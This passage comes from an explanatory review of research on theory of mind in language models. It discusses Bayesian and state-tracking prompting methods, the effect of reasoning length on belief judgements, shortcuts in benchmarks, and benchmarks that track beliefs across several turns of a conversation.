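| He thinks the shuttle leaves from the main entrance | 0.90 | 0.60 |
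| He suspects the plan changed while he was out | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| He thinks it leaves from the car park | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| He has no idea where it leaves from | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The program then checks whether the weight is concentrated on too few hypotheses. The usual measure is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 2.1, so the four hypotheses are equivalent to about two equally weighted ones. If this number is below a set threshold, the program draws four new hypotheses from the old ones in proportion to their weights. The first would be drawn 2.4 times on average, and the unlikely ones would usually be dropped. If the remaining hypotheses are too similar, the language model paraphrases them. Finally, the model writes a weighted summary, perhaps that Karl believes the shuttle leaves from the main entrance but may suspect a change, and the program inserts it after his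 remark.

Thought tracing only approximates Bayes' rule, because it sets each weight from the latest likelihood alone, without multiplying by the earlier weight. The wording of the hypotheses and the set the program has kept still reflect earlier evidence.

With GPT-4o, thought tracing scored 76.0 per cent on a reworded and harder version of ToMi, against 67.0 for chain of thought. On FANToM, Kim and colleagues counted a conversation as solved only if the model answered every question about it correctly. Chain of thought solved 40.7 per cent of conversations, and thought tracing followed by chain of thought solved 54.7. But on MMToM-QA, which asks what a person searching a house believes and wants, thought tracing alone lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47 to 44 per cent, though adding chain of thought raised it to 58. On the ToMi questions where the character's belief is true, GPT-4o did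 best by answering directly, scoring 80.5 per cent against 67.5 with thought tracing, which may sometimes lead a model to treat a character as ignorant when they are not.

Thought tracing always follows the same steps. *AutoToM* instead builds a different Bayesian model for each question. It takes the text and the question, extracts what an observer could see or hear, and starts with only the mental states that seem necessary. A language model proposes a few values for each and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and the program calculates the posterior. It then scores the result:

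U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two are equally likely. If U is too low, the program adds another variable, such as the person's goal, or goes back one step in the story.

In one example, a monkey nibbles a florist's roses without her knowing, and the florist, Kavya, starts arranging them into a bouquet. The program has to infer whether she believes they are fresh. Its first model contains only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes. This model gives a probability of 0.5, so with a penalty of 0.04 for its variables, U is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. The program therefore adds her goal and her action to the model. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet and starts arranging these roses probably thinks they are fresh.

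Across five benchmarks, the method raised GPT-4o's average from 63.4 to 80.9 per cent. But the score U rises with certainty, whether or not the answer is right. If the language model's first estimates are confident but wrong, the score won't prompt the program to look further.

Chen and colleagues, who object to tracking each belief separately, learn from behaviour how beliefs go together. At each step in a resident's account of a wildfire, a language model assesses six beliefs in the light of the latest observation and the previous beliefs. Its assessments feed a smaller trained model, which gives every combination of beliefs b a probability:

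P(b) ∝ exp( Σ φᵢ(bᵢ) + Σ φᵢⱼ(bᵢ, bⱼ) )

The first sum scores each belief by itself, and the second scores each pair, so one belief can make another more or less likely. The model then predicts the resident's next action. Its training data include what residents observed and did, but not what they believed.

With Qwen3-32B as the language model, the system predicted the final decision to stay or leave with 94.9 per cent accuracy, against 77.4 for AutoToM and 68.9 for the language model alone. The language model's accuracy and the F1 score that Chen and colleagues report for it are exactly what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. Most of the six learned beliefs also matched residents' own survey ratings better than the alternatives did. But the system had trained on evacuation data, while AutoToM and the plain language model had not, so the comparison can't separate the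 effect of the belief graph from that of the training. The study also did not include chain of thought.

### When a program keeps track

All these methods raise scores, but they combine tidying the text, tracking what has happened and who noticed, and reasoning about beliefs. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, try to measure these contributions separately with a system called PDDL-MIND. The name refers to the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which a programmer specifies each kind of action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. For instance, to grab an object, a person has to be where it is, and afterwards they are holding it.

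Yi and colleagues wrote definitions for seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. A language model translates the opening situation into this format, then translates the story into a list of actions. An ordinary program executes the list, ignoring any action whose conditions don't hold, and produces the exact state of the world after each step. The language model then uses chain of thought to answer the question from these states. The procedure takes three calls to the model.

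The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent on MMToM-QA and on MuMA-ToM, which involves several people acting and talking. For the "actions only" column, the model received the translated actions but not the resulting states.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Actions only | Actions and states | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 82.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 41.8 | 79.6 | 88.8 | 93.5 |

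On FANToM, supplying the states raised the score from 74.7 to 80.0, while people scored 87.5. In all three cases, the language model still had to answer the question itself. Much of what had looked like weak reasoning about minds was therefore trouble following the story.

On MMToM-QA, PDDL-MIND helped much more with questions about goals than with questions about beliefs. GPT-4o with chain of thought scored 85.3 per cent on beliefs and 43.5 on goals, and PDDL-MIND raised these scores to 91.0 and 85.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell slightly on beliefs, from 93.3 to 92.7, but rose from 51.5 to 89.0 on goals. Most of the apparent gap in theory of mind on this benchmark therefore came from the models' trouble working out what someone wanted from a long list of cupboards opened and closed, rather than from tracking beliefs.

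Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on such benchmarks mainly because they parse and track state poorly, and much less because they reason poorly about beliefs. Whether that is right depends on what counts as state tracking. Their program records where things are, but also which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard. Once it has recorded that Sally didn't see the chocolate move, there is little left to infer about what she believes. A psychologist could reasonably object that keeping such a record is a large part of theory of mind, and that the program did this for the model.

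Notes on what each character perceived seem to account for much of what the other methods gain. When Kim and colleagues removed these notes from thought tracing, GPT-4o lost 16.2 points on the reworded ToMi. It lost only 4.2 when they kept the notes and gave all hypotheses equal weight, so the Bayesian weighting helped, but less than the notes. PICTURE works almost entirely by writing such notes.

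Whether code or a language model updates the state matters less. Lei and colleagues replaced the code in RecToM with a language model applying the same rule, and no score fell by more than 1.5 points. When they kept the nested perspectives but stopped writing out the state after each event, GPT-5.4 lost 7 points on Hi-ToM, and Gemma 4, an open model from Google, lost 11.25. Models that have trouble tracking a changing situation through a long text do better when the current state is written out.

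If that is the main benefit, it should shrink as models get better at following a story, and it seems to have done so. AutoToM raised GPT-4o's score on Hi-ToM from 50.0 to 72.5 per cent. But when Lei and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, it scored 73.75 per cent with AutoToM and 69.75 with SymbolicToM, compared with 77.75 using chain of thought alone. They attribute this to the messages that characters send each other in Hi-ToM, which led both methods to update the wrong beliefs. Lei and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, so their results need some caution, but they show that a fixed procedure that helps a weaker model can lower a stronger model's score.

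Some errors remain even when the record is right. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of PDDL-MIND's failures with GPT-4o and attributed 13 to a faulty or incomplete record and 27 to reasoning. In one of the 27, Karen opens the microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. The program recorded this correctly, but the model concluded that she was looking for chips. Thought tracing made the same kind of mistake on the same benchmark, repeatedly proposing that people wanted things they had passed over. A list of what Karen saw can't correct this, because the model must also judge how likely someone who wanted chips would be to leave them there. Both systems leave this judgment, the likelihood in Bayes' rule, to the language model.

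A record is also only as complete as the text it is drawn from, and none of these procedures has the model ask for missing information.

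## Do longer reasoning traces improve judgements about beliefs?

PICTURE and RecToM prescribe what a language model writes before it answers. A reasoning model works without such a template, and its reasoning may run from a few lines to several thousand words. Longer reasoning usually helps with mathematics and code. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also helps with questions about other people's minds, and found that it often made performance worse.

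Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks. One of these, Hi-ToM, uses script-generated stories in which people enter and leave rooms, move objects and sometimes lie. It has 240 questions at each order, from order 0, where the question is where an object really is, to order 4, where a question might be where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is.

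ToMATO consists of conversations between language models playing characters, with questions about the characters' beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions and emotions, up to second order. In one conversation, Ethan says he has just been busy with his restaurant, and his friend Liam replies that he can tell something is wrong. The question is how Liam feels, and the options include frustration that Ethan isn't being open and anxiety about raising a sensitive topic. ToMBench covers a similar range with short first-order stories. In one, a manager who wants a good evaluation for an employee looks over the employee's review form, then nods as the employee walks past. According to the answer key, the manager wants to tell the employee that his evaluation is high, and the option "he is greeting him" is wrong.

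The table shows each ordinary model's accuracy in per cent, followed by that of its reasoning counterpart.

| Models compared | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o4-mini | 60.7, 54.7 | 82.2, 79.2 | 79.7, 80.3 |
| GPT-4o, then o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, then DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off, then on | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
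| Qwen3-32B, thinking off, then on | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |

The reasoning models scored higher than the ordinary models in every comparison on ToMBench, but lower in every comparison on ToMATO and in three of the five on Hi-ToM. Only the Qwen3 comparisons use the same model with and without reasoning, because Qwen3's thinking can be switched on or off. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, but o3 and o4-mini differ from GPT-4o in much more than reasoning. The ordinary models may also have reasoned a little on Hi-ToM. One prompt that Gong and colleagues reproduce includes an instruction to give a step-by-step analysis before the answer. If they used it throughout, they were comparing short reasoning with long reasoning.

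Hi-ToM's levels show where the losses come from.

| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 84.6 | 66.7 | 52.9 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 85.0 | 67.9 | 42.1 | 24.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.1 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
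| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 100.0 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 |

R1 beat V3 on first-order beliefs but trailed it at every higher level, and the gap grew with each one. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern with thinking on, though the gap grew more slowly. Qwen3-32B did better at all five levels with thinking on.

### Less thinking, better scores

Gong and colleagues then varied the models' reasoning effort. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 per cent at its highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference to scores.

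The Qwen3 models were also tested with a limit on thinking tokens. When a model reached the limit, its thinking block was closed and it had to answer. A limit of 1,500 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's score on Hi-ToM from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent, well above the 55.8 per cent it scored with thinking off. The effect on ToMATO was much smaller. Qwen3-32B rose from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent with a limit of 1,000 tokens, slightly below the 73.2 per cent it scored with thinking off.

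A modest amount of reasoning also helped ordinary models. When Gong and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step, its Hi-ToM score rose from 66.5 to 72.3 per cent. By contrast, R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM tended to be very long, many of them between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues call this "slow thinking collapse". They think questions about minds offer few intermediate results a model can check, so reasoning longer about a hard question adds noise and may replace a correct first idea.

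They also noticed that reasoning models often started from the answer options and looked for a reason to choose one. When they removed Hi-ToM's 15 options and had the models name the place themselves, R1's score rose from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1 to 62.9 per cent with thinking on, but fell from 55.7 to 51.0 with it off.

Slow-to-Fast, one of two remedies based on these observations, counts how often a model writes "wait", which often begins another round of checking. When the model is about to write it a third time, the program inserts an instruction to answer from intuition. On Hi-ToM, this raised the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on R1's outputs, from 57.1 to 70.1 per cent, and that of Qwen3-8B from 48.1 to 55.7. Qwen3-32B's score barely changed, at 68.2. On ToMBench, the method had almost no effect on most models and lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's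 score by 2.9 points.

Think-to-Match adds a second step that hides the options while the model thinks and shows them only when the model is ready to answer. This improved Hi-ToM scores but did not help on ToMATO or ToMBench, where many questions have several reasonable answers. In one ToMBench story, two girls watch other children on a playground, and one smiles at the other. Without seeing the options, a model decided that the smiling girl might be agreeing to go to the park, which wasn't one of the options.

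Gong and colleagues conclude that models should adapt their thinking to the question, partly because Qwen3-32B solves different questions with thinking on and off. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, it solved 107 with thinking and 97 without, but only 58 in both modes. This is weak evidence that the two modes have complementary strengths. If the two sets of correct answers were unrelated, they would still share about 43 questions by chance, so many of the differences may be luck.

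### Did the models run out of tokens?

A limit on output length could explain much of this. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed it. English text has roughly four or five characters per token, so a response that hit the cap would be between 8,000 and 10,000 characters long, the range where R1's errors are concentrated. A model that ran out of tokens while still reasoning would have given no answer, which was presumably scored as an error.

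It is unclear from the paper whether this happened. Its appendix plots response lengths but gives no count of responses that reached the limit, and does not explain how the team scored a response with no answer. The pseudo-code for both remedies ends a run at a maximum length and returns whatever the model has written by then. But Gong and colleagues describe their ordinary runs as unconstrained, and the limit may not have applied to R1 if they couldn't adjust that setting.

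Truncation would explain most of the other Hi-ToM results too. Harder questions produce longer traces, so more of them would hit the limit and the losses would grow with each order of belief. Raising o3's effort would also cause more truncation if the limit included its hidden reasoning. Removing 15 options would probably shorten the traces, since the model would have fewer possibilities to consider. Limiting the thinking would help because it guarantees an answer. Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM with a thinking limit of 2,000 tokens. If its ordinary runs stopped at 2,048, they had at most 48 more tokens of thinking, and the main difference was that the limited runs had to end with an answer.

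The Slow-to-Fast results also fit truncation better than hesitation as an explanation. If hesitation were the problem, a method that detects it should beat a simple length limit, but for Qwen3-8B the limit scored 70.6 per cent and Slow-to-Fast scored 55.7. Slow-to-Fast would not stop a model that runs past 2,048 tokens without writing "wait" three times.

Truncation probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. Gong and colleagues read wrong answers and found real mistakes. Some models assumed a character knew about a move that happened after he had left, and others treated a character's claim as a fact that everyone now knew. The team doesn't report how common each mistake was. Reasoning models also scored lower on ToMATO, where errors were less closely associated with long responses. Rerunning the same questions with a much higher limit would show how much of the collapse remains.

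Length alone does not ruin performance on Hi-ToM. GPT-5.4 got its perfect score there with RecToM, which used about three times as many tokens per question as Gong and colleagues' limit.

### Reworded tasks and true beliefs

De Haan and colleagues take a more favourable view of reasoning, based on much smaller tests. They ran Claude with thinking on and off, alongside GPT-5, R1 and Grok 3 mini. A response earned full marks if both the answer and the explanation were right, and half marks if it came close or the model corrected itself.

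With or without thinking, Claude scored about 95 per cent overall on the Strange Stories test, whose seven story types include white lies, sarcasm and double bluff. On the Imposing Memory test, which asks true-or-false questions about who thinks what about whom, it scored 100 per cent with thinking and 92 without. The gap was wider on simple belief tasks that de Haan and colleagues wrote themselves, each with a small change designed to mislead. Across the 14 questions, Claude averaged 71 per cent with thinking and 50 without.

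In one of these tasks, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label. He then reads the label, "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, its reply noted that Jake had packed the box himself, and it changed its answer. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could already solve the problem but didn't reliably find the solution. They conclude that reasoning mainly makes models more robust, without giving them a new way of thinking about minds. They suggest testing this by sampling many answers from a base model to see whether the right one appears, but they haven't done so.

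Even with reasoning, every model struggled on four of the 14 questions. Only GPT-5 earned at least half marks on any of them, and it did so on two. In one task, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where Adu will see it as soon as he comes back. In its reasoning, Claude identified a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would go to the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't picture the scene. But Claude may also have recognised a familiar story and given the usual answer, in which case the written reasoning only helped it justify the mistake.

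A similar problem appears in benchmark scores that de Haan and colleagues take from Kim and colleagues, who developed thought tracing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the reworded ToMi and on MMToM-QA, and the percentage of conversations solved on FANToM.

| Model and effort | ToMi, false beliefs | ToMi, true beliefs | FANToM, all questions | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 11.1 | 56.5 |
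| o3-mini, low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5 | 28.5 | 1.9 | 71.5 |
| o1, low | 98.5 | 37.0 | 28.3 | 76.5 |
| o1, high | 97.0 | 49.0 | 37.9 | 76.5 |

At high effort, o3-mini got almost every false-belief question right but treated most characters with true beliefs as if they were mistaken. Its average across the two kinds of question was 64 per cent at both effort settings. On a benchmark with only false-belief questions, this would have looked like a huge improvement. More effort improved o1's true-belief score, so this bias doesn't always grow with reasoning.

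The FANToM scores support the case for robustness, since a model has to be consistent to get a whole set of questions right. More reasoning effort raised o1's FANToM score by almost ten points. Neither model's overall score on any of these benchmarks dropped with more effort the way o3's did on Hi-ToM.

### Changing its mind about "some"

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that reasoning can lead a model to abandon an answer. It uses the kind of inference in Degen's cookie example. A speaker says "Some boys play", and the model decides whether the speaker believes that not all of them do. People usually conclude that the speaker does believe this.

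The researchers kept each model's weights fixed and changed only how much it reasoned, with a generous limit of 8,192 tokens. Full reasoning made Qwen3-8B 28 percentage points less likely to draw the usual conclusion, and Qwen3-32B 51 points less likely. Of 40 open models, 30 became reliably more literal about "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 also became more literal, by about 20 points at high effort. But reasoning made DeepSeek-V4 less literal about "some".

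Kou and colleagues also cut the traces off at successive points and made the model answer from what it had written so far. The Qwen models tended to accept the usual conclusion early in the trace but reject it by the end. In a separate test that limited the number of thinking tokens, Qwen3-8B was 37 points more likely to draw the conclusion after 128 tokens than with no thinking, but 22 points less likely after 1,024. Missing answers can't explain this change, because the model had to answer each time.

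*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes overthinking that only wastes tokens from overthinking that makes the answer worse. Whether Qwen3's revised answer about "some" is worse depends on the question. The later answer is better if the question is about literal truth, since "Some boys play" is true even if all of them do, but the earlier answer would usually be better for working out what the speaker believes.

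By contrast, thinking improved inferences that depend on context. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the reply means no only because of the question. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers, and it also helped with figurative language. Most of Ines's inferences from Karl's remarks depend on context in this way, since "it's direct" reveals his priorities only as an answer to her question about why he chose the nine.

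### Training small models to reason

Comparing finished models doesn't show whether training a model to reason teaches it anything about beliefs. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and earned a reward for a correct answer in the right format. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to produce the correct answers directly. The 3,200 training questions came from ExploreToM, another collection of synthetic stories, and from new Hi-ToM stories with beliefs up to third order.

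Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both worked well on fourth-order questions, which the models had never seen in training. The smallest model's score rose from 23.8 per cent to 85.8 per cent with reinforcement learning and to 88.2 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model reached about 94 per cent with either method.

The smaller models' written reasoning dwindled. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88 per cent shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM nearly doubled. The smallest models often just repeated the answer or imitated the prompt's format. The 7-billion-parameter models still wrote at length, and GPT-4o-mini's fourth-order score rose from 30.5 to 77.3 per cent when it was given the better one's traces, even with the conclusions removed. But fine-tuning on answers alone worked just as well, so Lu and colleagues suspected that the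 benchmarks could be solved without step-by-step reasoning about minds.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the reason in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They asked a language model to look for simple rules that could answer the questions correctly without reasoning about beliefs, then tested each rule on new questions. On Hi-ToM, a single rule scored 95 per cent overall and 99 per cent on third- and fourth-order questions. The rule was to name the place where the object was when the outermost character in the question left (Oliver, in the question about what Oliver thinks Chloe thinks). ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi also had shortcuts, while ToMATO and three other benchmarks passed.

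This makes Hi-ToM a doubtful measure of nested reasoning, especially for a model trained on it. It may also help explain why DeepSeek-V3 scored about 60 per cent on second-, third- and fourth-order questions alike. A model that worked through each nested belief would probably make more mistakes as the nesting deepened, but a rule about one character's exit works equally well at any depth. But nobody has shown that V3 uses such a rule. Gong and colleagues' ToMATO results don't have this problem, although most of the gaps in them were only a few points.

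Zhong and colleagues then repeated the training comparison on benchmarks that had passed, and added reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on OpenToM, a set of longer stories about characters who move each other's belongings.

| Training | All questions | First order | Second order | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 50.7 | 45.7 | 36 |
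| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1 | 95.0 | 77.3 | 65 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 78.7 | 92.7 | 79.0 | 36 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1 | 95.0 | 87.7 | 76 |

Here, the model with written reasoning matched supervised fine-tuning on first-order questions and beat it by ten points on second-order ones. It also had the best score on attitude questions, such as how Matthew, who loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, feels when Grant moves them away. Attitude questions account for more than half of the ten-point overall gap between reinforcement learning with and without reasoning. On ToMATO, that gap was only three points.

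The reasoning model's accuracy also fell less when Zhong and colleagues altered OpenToM stories slightly so that the right answer changed, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike". It fell by 8 points, compared with 17 for the supervised model. But when they trained both kinds of model on ExploreToM, which contains shortcuts, the reasoning model came last of the three. This largely explains why Lu and colleagues saw no advantage for reasoning.

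Others have also found that high scores after training may not carry over. Sarangi and Salam trained small models on various combinations of these benchmarks in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* The title of an earlier version was its conclusion, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025).

### Answers without a trace

Since written reasoning helps so little with simple belief questions, a model must be able to work out the answer internally. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how two ordinary models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, do this when asked for the answer alone.

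In one of the researchers' stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. In the matching version, Alice watches him move it. The researchers ran the model on both versions and copied the output of one attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, from one run into the other. If this pushed the model towards a different answer, the head was helping to produce the answer. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads in the model.

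Two largely separate groups of attention heads stood out. Heads in the middle-to-late layers registered whether Alice's belief was out of date. Heads in later layers retrieved either the old or the new location, and the signal from the first group helped determine which.

The earlier group did the same job in prompts that involved no beliefs. In some, the model had to say what a photograph shows when the truck in it has since moved. Others used Python code that copies a list and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old value. Across all heads, the pattern of effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with that for code.

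Sahin and colleagues then took the average difference in these heads' output between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs, and added it while the model was reading about Alice. This shifted the answer slightly more than the difference measured in the belief stories did. The difference from code had about three-quarters of that effect. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. On questions about code, the difference from belief stories had 36 per cent of the effect of the difference from code.

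The model therefore seems to handle Alice's belief much as it handles any stored record that no longer matches the world. Bloom and German raised a similar possibility about three-year-olds, who fail the photograph task too. In adults, though, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues found nothing comparable in the models, but they don't rule out that other parts of the models deal specifically with beliefs.

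A model could answer a first-order question by checking whether one record is out of date. A nested belief requires several such checks, each about the right person, so written reasoning could help more. That would fit Zhong and colleagues' finding that reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning on second-order questions but not on first-order ones. This explanation remains a guess, because Sahin and colleagues tested only first-order beliefs, in three story templates with two possible answers each. They also haven't tested a character whose belief changes more than once, such as someone who sees an object move and later hears, wrongly, that it is back where it started. They cite work in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 per cent on stories that a search program had selected to be difficult.

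## Can models keep up with beliefs that change over several turns?

In the stories about Sally, Liam and Alice, a belief becomes outdated only once, and the question comes at the end. In conversation, people learn some things, miss others and change their minds from one remark to the next, so a listener has to keep revising what they think each person believes.

Suppose Ines, Karl and Petra are at their hotel after the wedding, arranging breakfast.

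| Turn | What happens | When Karl thinks breakfast is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Petra tells the other two that breakfast is at nine | Nine |
| 2 | Karl goes upstairs, and Petra tells Ines that it has moved to ten | Nine |
| 3 | Karl comes back, and Ines mentions that she is looking forward to a lie-in | Nine |
| 4 | Petra shows Karl the hotel's message about the new time | Ten |

At turn 2, Karl doesn't hear the news, so he still believes what Petra said first. At turn 3 he hears something new, but it shouldn't change his mind, because many people would call getting up for nine o'clock a lie-in. Only the message at turn 4 gives him a good reason to switch to ten.

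Suppose a reader overlooks Karl's trip upstairs and assumes from turn 2 that he knows about the change. If Karl says at turn 3 that he'll set his alarm for half past eight, the reader has to explain why he would get up so early, and may conclude that he wants a walk before breakfast. The first mistake has led to a second, about what Karl wants. At turn 4 "ten" becomes the right answer, so the first mistake would show only if someone asked when Karl found out.

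Several benchmarks test this kind of tracking. In all of them, the model only reads a conversation or story about other people. It can't ask Karl anything, and its answers don't affect him.

### Who heard what

Kim and Sclar, who later developed thought tracing, built *FANToM* (2023) with colleagues to test models on the problem at turn 2. They had an older OpenAI model write 256 conversations in which people leave and return after the others have talked about something else. In one, Kailey is away while Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. The model under test has to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is, list everyone who knows the breed, and say whether each person knows it, yes or no. All these questions depend on who heard Linda, so the researchers counted a set as solved only if every answer was right.

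GPT-4 chose the right belief from two options 73.3 per cent of the time, but it answered every question correctly in only 12.3 per cent of the question sets. Chain of thought raised the share of sets solved to 26.6 per cent, while people solved 87.5 per cent. When the models had to list who knew something, they more often included people who hadn't heard it than left out people who had. With chain of thought, most models wrongly included fewer people but wrongly left out more. o3-mini later showed the same trade-off at high reasoning effort.

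Kim and colleagues also tested whether models lose track of facts in longer text. They used both full conversations, which averaged about 25 turns, and shortened versions of about 14 turns that kept only the part around one person's absence. Without chain of thought, GPT-4 solved 12.3 per cent of sets from the short version and 4.5 per cent from the full one. Its score on the two-option belief questions fell proportionally less, from 73.3 to 65.9. Length may not explain all of the decline, since people also join and leave more often in the full conversations.

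Newer models such as GPT-5.4 do much better, but Lei and colleagues' FANToM score for GPT-5.4 is probably for single questions, which are easier than complete sets.

### A new answer after every round

In FANToM, a person either heard a fact or didn't. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses 395 real negotiations, in which beliefs form gradually. Two people play neighbours at a campsite who have to divide packages of food, water and firewood. After each round, annotators recorded how each camper ranked the three items and how each thought the other ranked them.

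One of these negotiations takes four rounds. In the first two, both campers ask what the other needs most and neither gives a ranking, so the right answer is that neither knows the other's priorities yet. In the third, the second camper says that food is important and water isn't, and asks for all the firewood and two packages of food. The first camper should now think that the other ranks food first, firewood second and water last. In the fourth, the second camper settles for one package of food but still wants all the firewood, and the annotators moved firewood to the top of the ranking. A careful reader could dispute that label, because someone who gives up food may just be compromising.

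*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses 525 persuasive dialogues written by a language model. In one, Bob wants Alice to come on a tour of a botanical garden, but she would rather go shopping. Bob wants the same thing throughout, and GPT-4o identified the persuader's wishes 98.8 per cent of the time. Alice's attitude is harder to follow. After Bob describes the rare flowers, she says the tour sounds interesting but may not be worth giving up shopping for, which counts as neutral. A turn later she finds it intriguing but still wants to shop, which counts as unlikely to go.

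The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without and then with chain of thought. A dialogue counts as solved only if the model answers every question of a given type correctly. The "listener" is the person being persuaded.

| Questions | Model | Single answers | Whole dialogues | People, single and whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegotiationToM, beliefs | GPT-4 | 57.6, 58.2 | 10.6, 14.2 | 91.1, 75.4 |
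| PersuasiveToM, listener's desires | GPT-4o | 50.1, 68.7 | 19.4, 6.6 | 84.6, 61.1 |
| PersuasiveToM, listener's beliefs | GPT-4o | 80.0, 83.6 | 36.2, 45.4 | 87.9, 55.6 |
| PersuasiveToM, listener's intentions | GPT-4o | 88.8, 87.5 | 65.7, 62.0 | 94.5, 81.8 |

A model can score low on whole dialogues without losing track as a conversation goes on. The average negotiation has about twelve utterances, each with its own belief label. A model that got 58 per cent of the labels right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get every label right in fewer than one dialogue in a hundred. GPT-4 did so in 14 in a hundred, so its mistakes must cluster in certain dialogues. They could cluster because an early error spoils later answers, or because some negotiators are harder to read than others.

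The opposite happened with the listener's desires in PersuasiveToM. Chain of thought made GPT-4o much better at single questions, yet it answered every question correctly in only a third as many dialogues. With almost five questions per dialogue and 68.7 per cent of answers right, random mistakes would have left about 17 per cent of dialogues free of errors, but the actual figure was 6.6. The errors must therefore have been spread across nearly every dialogue, which could happen if the model regularly misjudged one stage of the conversation. Yu and colleagues found that the listener's first refusal and final agreement were easy to recognise, and that the wavering in between caused most of the trouble. But they report the same 6.6 per cent for InternLM2.5, a much smaller model, so the figure may be a mistake. The labels for the listener's desires may also be unreliable, because another language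 model supplied most of them and neutral is hard to tell from unlikely.

Some errors in these tests have little to do with tracking changes in belief. When Chan and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each preference rank separately, its belief score on NegotiationToM dropped from 57.6 to 36.9 per cent. In some cases it correctly said that a camper wanted water most and food least, but answered that there was no information about the second choice, even though only firewood was left.

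### Old beliefs and new ones

Karl's first belief still matters after he has given it up, because it explains why he set his alarm so early. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests whether models can recover such earlier beliefs. In the study, Llama 3 70B plays both sides of a conversation and writes each character's private thoughts before each line. A change of belief is planned for a particular turn. In one scenario, Alex wants a same-day table at a restaurant, but Ben, the manager, knows that it requires 24 hours' notice. Alex learns this at turn 4.

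The researchers asked six ordinary language models what the character believed before and after the change, and when the change happened. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. On average, the models scored 63.9 per cent on the new belief but only 27.7 per cent on the old one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1 per cent on old beliefs, far enough below chance to suggest that it favoured a particular wrong option, probably the newer belief.

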